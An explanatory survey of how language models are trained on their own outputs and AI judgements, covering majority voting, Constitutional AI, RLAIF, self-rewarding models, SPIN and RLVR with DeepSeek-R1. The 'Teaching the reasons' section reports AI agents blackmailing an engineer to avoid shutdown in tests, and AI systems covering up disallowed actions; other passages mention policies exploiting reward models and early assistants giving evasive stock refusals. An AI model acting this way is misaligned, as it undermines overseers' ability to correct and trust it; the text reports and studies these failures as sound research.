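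Many questions have no recorded answer. In 2022, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* proposed sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. The paper suggested using these votes to produce fine-tuning data. Huang, Gu and colleagues did so in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), using Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM.

PaLM wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and the program kept all those that reached the most common answer. In the paper's example, the question is how much a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses cost with a 20% tip. Two solutions give $108, and a third leaves out the appetizer and gives $96. The most common answer is $108, so the model trains on the first two solutions.

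The training raised PaLM's single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost matching the 74.4% it had reached before training by voting among several answers. With voting, the trained model scored 82.1%. Accuracy also rose on datasets whose questions the model had not trained on. When PaLM generated the training questions as well as the answers, its single-answer accuracy on GSM8K reached 66.2%.

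When the vote is wrong, the filter keeps incorrect solutions and discards any correct ones. Huang and colleagues found that this did little harm on GSM8K because the model's wrong answers tended to differ from one another. Suppose 28 of 32 solutions to one question agree on the right answer, while only ten solutions to another agree on a wrong answer. The filter then keeps 28 good examples and ten bad ones.

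Agreement helps only if the wrong answers are scattered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a vote can find the right answer even when a model is correct only 30% of the time, if the other 70% is spread over ten answers at 7% each. But if 40% of the solutions share one misconception, the vote selects that wrong answer, and more samples make that result more certain. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

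The derivation for ReST-EM still applies here, but the reward is agreement with the majority. Fine-tuning therefore raises the probability of the most popular answer, whether or not it is right. In the example with the misconception, the mistaken answer's 40% share would grow and the 30% share would shrink. The mistake would win the next vote by a larger margin, and further rounds would make it harder to correct. Huang and colleagues ran only one round, but they found signs that the model's answers had become less varied. After training, voting worked best at a sampling temperature (a setting for randomness) of 1.2, compared with 0.7 before.

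### Failed tests as a source of new data

GSM8K and MATH are no longer difficult for leading models, so a score of 42% on MATH would no longer be a reason to choose one. Developers still use the basic method, but generating and filtering data have become separate stages of larger systems. Yang and colleagues treat these stages as data acquisition and data selection, followed by training, refining answers during use, and continuous evaluation.

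STaR and ReST-EM learn mainly from problems the model can already solve. But in *Programming with Data*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the problems the model gets wrong to decide what new training data to write. They compare this to debugging software, with the training data as source code and a benchmark as the test suite.

The ProDa system starts from textbook-level documents in 16 disciplines. A strong language model extracts concepts, relations between concepts, and chains of reasoning that connect them. The concepts and relations become 160,000 training examples, and the chains become test questions. Because the examples and questions come from the same structure, the system can trace a question that a model answers incorrectly to the material the question depends on.

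After the first round of training, another model examines each error. If the trained model lacks or confuses a fact, ProDa writes examples that contrast the confused concepts. If it has the facts but combines them wrongly, ProDa writes examples with the intermediate steps. When asked why high blood potassium makes cells less excitable, one model overlooked the inactivation of sodium channels. ProDa traced the error to that concept and wrote new examples about it, and the retrained model answered correctly. Each retraining starts from the base model and includes some of the original data on other topics to prevent forgetting.

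Pan and colleagues tested nine Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion weights. One round of repair raised every model's average score, with a median gain of 3.7 points. The largest gain, 32.7 points, went to a Llama model that at first could not follow the test format. The best model, Qwen-3-32B, rose from 77.4% to 79.5%, above GPT-5.4's 76.8%. But five of the nine models got worse at astronomy.

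These gains are hard to interpret because the researchers measured them on the same benchmark whose results had determined the new training data. The training examples did not copy the test questions, but they covered exactly the points that the models had missed. A fairer test would have used a separate set of questions from the same documents. On 12 subjects from MMLU, the repaired models scored a median of only 0.27 points above their base models. This suggests that the extra training did no general harm and that most of the improvement was specific to ProDa's own material.

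ProDa also depends less on the model's own answers than earlier methods. The trained model supplies the mistakes, while a stronger model extracts the knowledge from the documents. ProDa is therefore partly distillation, although the loop can run without a person correcting each example.

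## Using models instead of people as judges

Majority voting works only when answers are short enough to match. If a model writes 32 cover letters, no two will be the same, so something has to judge which is better. By late 2022, researchers were using language models as judges. The rest of preference training could stay the same, with the comparisons used to train a reward model or used directly in DPO. But a policy trained this way also learns the judge's mistakes.

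### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human comparisons, often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions because crowdworkers had favoured evasive answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They wrote 16 principles in ordinary English instead of collecting human labels for harm. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

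The first, supervised stage starts with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it also helps with harmful requests. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. A program then prompted the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and the critique mentioned invasion of privacy. When prompted to rewrite the answer, the model advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble. The researchers ran four such rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, about three-quarters of them written by models, and drew a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

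The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Asking large models directly for a revision worked almost as well as asking for a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

In the second stage, a feedback model replaces the human who compares answers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt, and the feedback model receives them as options A and B, along with one of the principles. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.3 and "B" 0.1, the label is 75% for A. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, its labels were close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by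 limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%.

Crowdworkers then talked with pairs of models and chose the better reply. At any given level of helpfulness, they found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favored the constitutional models, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless. The other models had learned from older labels that probably rewarded evasion. Some of the gap therefore reflects a change of instructions, which is much easier to make by editing 16 sentences than by replacing tens of thousands of labels.

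Too much training was again a problem, making the models harsh or leading them to add "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The method still relied heavily on people, who supplied all the helpfulness labels, and the researchers chose the principles in what they describe as an ad hoc way.

### AI feedback against human feedback

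In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested whether AI labels could match human ones with everything else held equal, which Bai and colleagues had not done. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The Google team trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on three tasks, using either the human labels in existing datasets or labels from the much larger PaLM 2 Large.

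The larger model first wrote out its reasoning about the two answers, and the program then recorded the model's probabilities for "1" and "2". Because models can favour whichever answer comes first, the program repeated this with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the results. If an answer got 70% when shown first and 50% when shown second, its label was 60%.

| Human judgement | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
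|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the SFT model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the SFT model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| Direct scoring preferred to the SFT model | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF in the table is statistically significant. On prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, human raters judged 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Both methods produced longer answers than the SFT model, but still beat it after a correction for length.

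Using a large model to label data for a small one is partly distillation, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore repeated the summary experiment with a labeller the same size as the policy, and people still preferred the result to the SFT model 68% of the time. Direct scoring, the last row of the table, uses no reward model. Instead, a small PaLM 2 rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model the policy started from. The 66% in that cell is therefore a case of a model improving through its own judgement, although the judge never changed.

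### One model as writer and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the judge change during training as well. They argued that a reward model fitted to human choices and then frozen limits what the policy can learn. If one model both writes responses and judges them, training might improve both skills.

They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept the gradings that agreed with the human order. After that the loop ran as follows:

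1. A fixed model writes new prompts, following Self-Instruct.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times out of five, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the program averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the next round begins.

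Round 1 in the table is the model after fine-tuning on the human data, so only rounds 2 and 3 used the model's own scores.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of two answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K word problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

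The third model beat the listed scores of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4. Its judging also improved slightly, even though the loop added no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is one more instruction to follow, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better.

It is unclear how much of the doubled win rate reflects better answers. The answers grew to 2.3 times their original length, and the judge on AlpacaEval 2 was GPT-4, another language model that may have the same bias toward long answers. Yuan and colleagues concede that length may be a factor. They also compared answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and their ranking matched GPT-4's, but they used only 50 prompts. The gains were mostly in writing, role-play and general knowledge. Mathematics scores barely changed on one test and fell on GSM8K, perhaps because a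 five-point score for helpfulness is a poor measure of whether a calculation is right.

### Judging the judgements

In self-rewarding, the judge improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta and two universities, adds direct training for judging. The same model takes a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two gradings of one answer and picks the one that follows the scoring rules more accurately.

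Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers generated seven answers to each prompt and 11 gradings of each answer. They picked the answer whose scores varied the most, because the judge was least certain about it, and had the meta-judge compare that answer's gradings in pairs, in both orders. They then ranked the gradings using a calculation like the one for chess ratings. They used the best and worst gradings as a DPO pair to train the judge, and also trained on the usual pairs of answers.

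To keep answers from growing longer, the program also chose the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score and rejected the longest among those near the bottom. For example, if scores run from 2.5 to 4.5 and the tolerance is a tenth of that range, the program chooses a 1,200-character answer with a score of 4.4 over a 2,000-character answer with 4.5. Over four rounds, answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about four points.

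But the meta-judge had no correct score to check against, and its judgments drifted quickly. It preferred the grading with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. It chose whichever grading came first 44% of the time in the first round and 68% in the second, even though the researchers had corrected for order. As a result, the judge learned to give higher scores. Its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

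The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and then continued with the answers alone. The judge's agreement with human rankings had risen at first but did not keep rising. When each judge picked its own best and worst answers, the trained judge agreed with GPT-4 on 64.5% of pairs by the fourth round, compared with 64.4% for the judge from plain self-rewarding. The extra training did help the policy improve while it lasted.

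### SPIN and the limit of human answers

A third design does without scores. In SPIN, from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, the answer in the fine-tuning dataset always wins and the model's own answer always loses. With y as the human answer, y′ as the current model's answer and p_t as the current model, the next model p minimises

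SPIN loss = average of ℓ( λ log[p(y|x) / p_t(y|x)] − λ log[p(y′|x) / p_t(y′|x)] )

where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^−z). This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β, except that the reference model is replaced each round and nobody has to compare anything. The paper calls it self-play because the new model tries to tell human text from the old model's text, then becomes the next opponent.

One example is a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. In the dataset's answer, the respondent admits to having no current figures. The original model made up percentages for cars, buses and bicycles, but after one round of SPIN it gave a description without numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning had already trained the model on the dataset's answer, but only SPIN also made the invented figures less likely.

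The method has to stop once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the human ones. Call the expression inside ℓ the gap, z. If y and y′ come from the same distribution, the two log terms have the same average whatever the new model is, so the average of z is zero. Because ℓ curves upwards, the average of ℓ(z) can't be lower than ℓ at the average of z:

average of ℓ(z) ≥ ℓ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

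The current model already achieves this value, since leaving it unchanged makes every gap zero. No update can lower the loss further, even if better answers exist.

Before that point, the ideal update is

p_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) × ( p_data(y|x) / p_t(y|x) )^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution of human answers. Suppose people choose one of two answers 80% of the time and the model does so 50% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share goes to 67%, then 74%, then 77%. Each round gains less than the one before.

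The experiments showed the same pattern. SPIN raised a 7-billion-weight model's average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The average rose 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second, and less in later rounds. After two rounds, the model scored higher than a version of the same model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. More epochs of ordinary fine-tuning added less than a point.

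Chen and colleagues say that a fixed set of human answers limits SPIN's performance. In their experiments, the answers came from UltraChat, whose makers had generated them with OpenAI's models, so the limit was set by those models rather than by humans. SPIN is perhaps best understood as a more effective form of imitation. It aims for the same distribution as supervised fine-tuning but also learns from the model's own mistakes.

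### Length, position and a model's own taste

Position bias is the easiest of the judges' biases to remove, since the program can ask about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and average the results. But averaging doesn't restore the information lost to the bias. If a judge always picks the first answer, every pair gets a label of 50%, so a model trained on those labels can't learn which answers are better. Lee and colleagues found that position bias was worse in small judges, which developers would most like to use for millions of labels.

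Length bias is harder to correct, because a longer answer is sometimes better. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, stricter length control in the plain self-rewarding model cut answers from about 2,000 to 1,800 characters. The length-adjusted win rate hardly changed, but the raw win rate fell from 35.4% to 32.0%. Which setting is better depends on whether the reader values the extra text.

A judge's preference for its own output works differently when the same model writes both answers. It then favours the answer that is more typical of the model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the purest version, in which the reward for an answer is simply the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

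r(y|x) = log π_t(y|x)

Putting this reward into the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with the current model π_t as the reference, gives a new policy proportional to π_t raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If one answer starts at 60% and the other at 40%, the first rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Nothing in the calculation depends on which answer is right. The paper cites experiments in which rewards of this kind beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks, so the answer a model initially favors must often be correct there. Where it is wrong, each round makes the wrong answer more probable, as repeated majority voting does.

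One remedy is to ask the judge narrower questions. Lambert describes rubric-based rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. For a reply about a medicine, the judge might check whether it states the maximum dose, names the main interaction and says when to see a doctor. The reward is the share of these criteria the reply meets. A reply that omits the dose can earn at most two thirds of the full reward, however long or pleasant it is.

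Small changes to such instructions can greatly affect a model's judgments. Yuan and colleagues tried two five-point grading prompts on the same model. It agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time when the prompt awarded points for separate qualities, but only 26.6% of the time when the prompt described five overall levels of quality. The second figure is below chance, presumably because many answers tied. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of, and a policy can learn to mention every item without being useful.

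Developers can also train a separate judge on human comparisons. This removes the circularity but not necessarily the bias. When the Meta-Rewarding researchers used an outside reward model with 34 billion weights to choose their pairs, the length-adjusted win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the 8-billion-weight model judged its own answers. They suspect the larger model favored long answers. A third option is to combine many cheap AI labels with a few careful human ones. Lee and colleagues tried a simple mixture in 2023 and found no gain over human labels alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites new work that offers mathematical guarantees for combining the two.

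### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has since returned to written principles to address a failure that comparisons of chat answers had missed. In tests using fictional scenarios, AI agents from several companies blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail mostly to gaps in safety training, which for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

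Anthropic first had Claude generate thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests, and a model acting as judge kept about 10,000 responses that avoided the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on these responses cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the company's usual preference model, a reward model trained for RLHF on a different kind of conversation, did even worse, probably because it was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such situations.

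Adding ethical reasoning to the training responses helped far more than filtering them better. The researchers gave Claude instructions about honesty and respect for rules while it wrote the responses, then removed the instructions before training. Claude behaved the same way in the new responses but discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and using 85 million tokens of such data lowered it to about 1%.

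A much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens, in which a person faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, did as well. Models trained on it also did better in broader automated audits, whereas data that resembled the tests mainly improved the test results. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how it should behave. This step, a form of the critique and revision of 2022, was the most important part of the process, and without it the rate was 19%.

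Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers do not fully understand why these methods work, and their tests cover only a few kinds of misconduct in Anthropic's models.

It is unclear how widely the effects of such training carry over. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey argues that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly to anticipate how training will affect alignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results.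 Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to vanish after the model was trained to reason. On realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour.

These findings may be compatible with Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues followed training on their documents with reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which encourages the same behaviour as the documents. OpenAI followed its documents with training for reasoning, which may not have favoured any particular behaviour on these questions. If so, what a model learns from documents lasts when later training reinforces it, and a developer that uses most of its computing power for training on mathematics and programming can't count on it lasting.

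Results are better for failures that developers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten problems had public benchmarks, whereas a public benchmark was missing when Claude 4's chat training left blackmail unaddressed.

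## Reinforcement learning with answers that can be checked

A model that judges answers brings its own biases into training. Some problems don't need a model as judge, because a program can check the answer by comparing a number with an answer key or running a piece of code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from such programs. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to the recipe for Tülu 3.

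### From a problem to an update

Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a problem that has a known answer or a set of tests.
2. The policy writes several solutions, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
3. A checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It ignores the reasoning.
4. An update makes the tokens of the better solutions more probable and those of the worse ones less so.

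Unlike STaR and ReST-EM, RLVR also learns from the wrong answers.

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a value model to estimate what score to expect. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average score of several solutions to the same problem. For solution i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

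Suppose the policy writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. Every token in a solution receives that solution's advantage, even the tokens in any bad steps of a correct solution. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so training reinforces a correct solution more strongly when correct solutions are rarer.

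When all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A later variant, DAPO, filters out such groups. Another, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems.

A value model is also hard to train for long reasoning, because it has to predict the final reward from a partial solution, and the language model may later notice a mistake and change course. In a comparison by DeepSeek, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did almost as well. GRPO's main advantages are therefore lower memory use and less tuning.

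### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI gave the first prominent public sign of what this kind of training could do when it announced its o1 model in September 2024. It published two curves, which Lambert reproduces. They show o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rising with the computing power used, both in training and in answering. OpenAI did not publish its training method.

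In January 2025, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion weights. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples would limit which ways of reasoning the model tried. Their prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer, each inside its own tags. They gave one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags. They did not use a reward model for reasoning problems because they had seen language models exploit reward models during long training runs.

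Each training step used 32 problems and 16 solutions per problem. After 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. A majority vote over several solutions raised it to 86.7%. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at $2 an hour, not counting the cost of the base model.

The solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward favoured length. This was probably because longer attempts left room for checking and were right more often, so the updates made them more common. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, tried another approach when one failed. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In an example from that period, it stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots to go through the steps again.

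It is hard to say how much of this behaviour was new, because the base model's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1 and could not have learned from its reasoning. The trained model scored 22.3% on the same AIME, far below R1-Zero but well above the 7.9% of the standard instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can thus produce a large gain without examples from an earlier reasoning model.

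### Adding the other stages back

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. The model was also poor at following instructions. To make a usable assistant, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four steps.

| Model | AIME 2024, % correct | Instructions followed (IF-Eval), % | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
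| R1 after fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with checks and preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The readable solutions in the second row came from R1-Zero. A program kept those with correct answers, people rewrote some in a conversational style, and another DeepSeek model rewrote the rest to match. Training on these solutions made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which the researchers attribute to the small dataset. They warn that R1's vivid first-person reasoning is largely a product of this rewriting and not a sign of human-like intelligence.

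To stop the model from mixing languages, the next step added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly lowered performance, but the developers accepted the loss because readers preferred the result. The last step used preference-based rewards in only the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because training on them for longer led the policy to exploit the reward model. R1 combines supervised fine-tuning, filtered answers, preference training and RLVR. Most of its mathematical skill was already present in R1-Zero, and the methods other than RLVR made it pleasant to use.

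### Distillation in smaller models

Guo and colleagues also compared two ways to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. They gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The fine-tuned copy scored 72.6% and 57.2%.

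For a small model, copying a strong teacher took less computation and worked better than learning from its own attempts. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion weights hardly improved on the AIME under reinforcement learning and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, perhaps because its developers had specialised it in mathematics, so size is not the only factor. Still, copying a teacher probably won't take the field much beyond what the teacher can do.

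### What pass@k measures

The results of R1-Zero can mean two things. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to solve new problems, or it may have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If n samples include c correct ones, the usual estimate is

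pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the group of eight with two correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 79%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and problems with images. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

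Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%. The trained model is more useful to someone who asks once, but someone willing to sample many times can no longer get a solution to the second problem.

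Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in their base models and limited by them. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. Sampling the trained model more randomly recovered only part of the lost coverage. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled by fine-tuning on R1's outputs beat its base model at every number of samples k.

The evidence for an absolute limit is weaker than the evidence for the crossing curves. Part of the evidence for a limit comes from a test that measured the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions, and that test used only two AIME problems. Pass@k also depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. Even random typing would produce a correct proof given enough attempts, so the claim that "the base model could already do it" is meaningful only with a practical limit on k.

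### Checking the reasoning as well

As with STaR, a model can reach a correct final answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a solution only if its final answer was correct and a judge model accepted its reasoning. By ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR-trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. By the stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts.

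They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of solutions with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and p = 0.3, these come to about +1.0 and −0.43. Sound reasoning becomes more common as long as α is greater than β. If a mistaken shortcut often gives the right answer, the shortcut can spread instead. In their own training run, accuracy on the easier problems approached 100% while a substantial share of the solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

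This reply has weaknesses too. The judge was a small model distilled from a later version of R1, so its verdicts may have been biased toward the style of reasoning models, although the researchers checked some of them by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions themselves, and found that for 24 of 25 very hard grade-school problems that the base model had solved, at least one solution had correct reasoning. Guessing is a bigger problem on the AIME, but they found sound reasoning there for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. On easier tests such as MATH-500, Wen and colleagues saw little difference between the models, and on Minerva they saw no improvement.

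### Longer training and evidence from 2026

Another reply was that earlier training runs had been too short and had used too narrow a range of tasks. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tested a method called ProRL, which trained for more steps on more varied tasks and regularly replaced the reference model in the KL penalty. They reported that the model learned solutions its base model could not find, especially on tasks where the base model had been weak. But according to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

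Experiments in 2026 support both sides. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tested an ordinary RLVR recipe and found no new ability, so its developers cancelled a longer run. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a tie on AIME problems. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do and found a large expansion.

| Experiment | Attempts per problem | Solved by the starting model | Solved after RLVR |
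|---|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why*, 30 problems | 64 | 20 | 19 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 120 AIME problems | 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| *AuXSpec*, about 300 specification problems | 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |

In *AuXSpec*, only the trained model solved 33 of the problems, and only the starting model solved one. This gap is hard to explain by greater reliability alone, though more attempts might have narrowed it. By contrast, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them when given 64 attempts at each.

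*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a controlled set of problems at five levels of difficulty. With 64 attempts, the base model solved half of the easiest problems, one of the 16 at the next level and none of the harder ones. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers brought quick gains that then levelled off. Reinforcement learning worked more slowly but kept improving the model, and its lead was largest on the harder problems.

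*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings, arguing that RLVR creates new abilities by improving the simple skills that make them up. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It can already do every step, but it will solve the whole problem only about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 12% of the time, which in practice is a new ability.

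The results so far fit this account fairly well. Base models are trained on a great deal of competition mathematics, so they can often find a solution if given many attempts, and RLVR mostly makes that solution more likely. Models have more room to learn on less familiar tasks. But the experiments also differ in their models, length of training and methods, so the type of task may not fully explain the results.

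### A small number of decisions

Zhang and colleagues tried to find where in a solution the improvement occurs. They took Qwen3-4B-Base, which solved 10.0% of AIME problems per attempt, and a version trained with GRPO, which solved 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the trained model's choice instead. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain.

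Some of the benefit came from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. Imitating other habits did not help. The trained model often used the word "Wait", but inserting it by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%. Pausing to check seems to help only in the right place, and the rule did not put "Wait" there.

The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. It produced more varied solutions, so the gain in accuracy does not seem to require all the loss of variety that usually comes with RLVR. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies the problems at risk as those the base model solves only occasionally, and tries to protect them by keeping the policy closer to the base model on certain prompts.

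### Random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on MATH-500 and the AIME even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. A random reward gives a correct answer no better chance of a high advantage than a wrong one, so it cannot have taught the models any mathematics.

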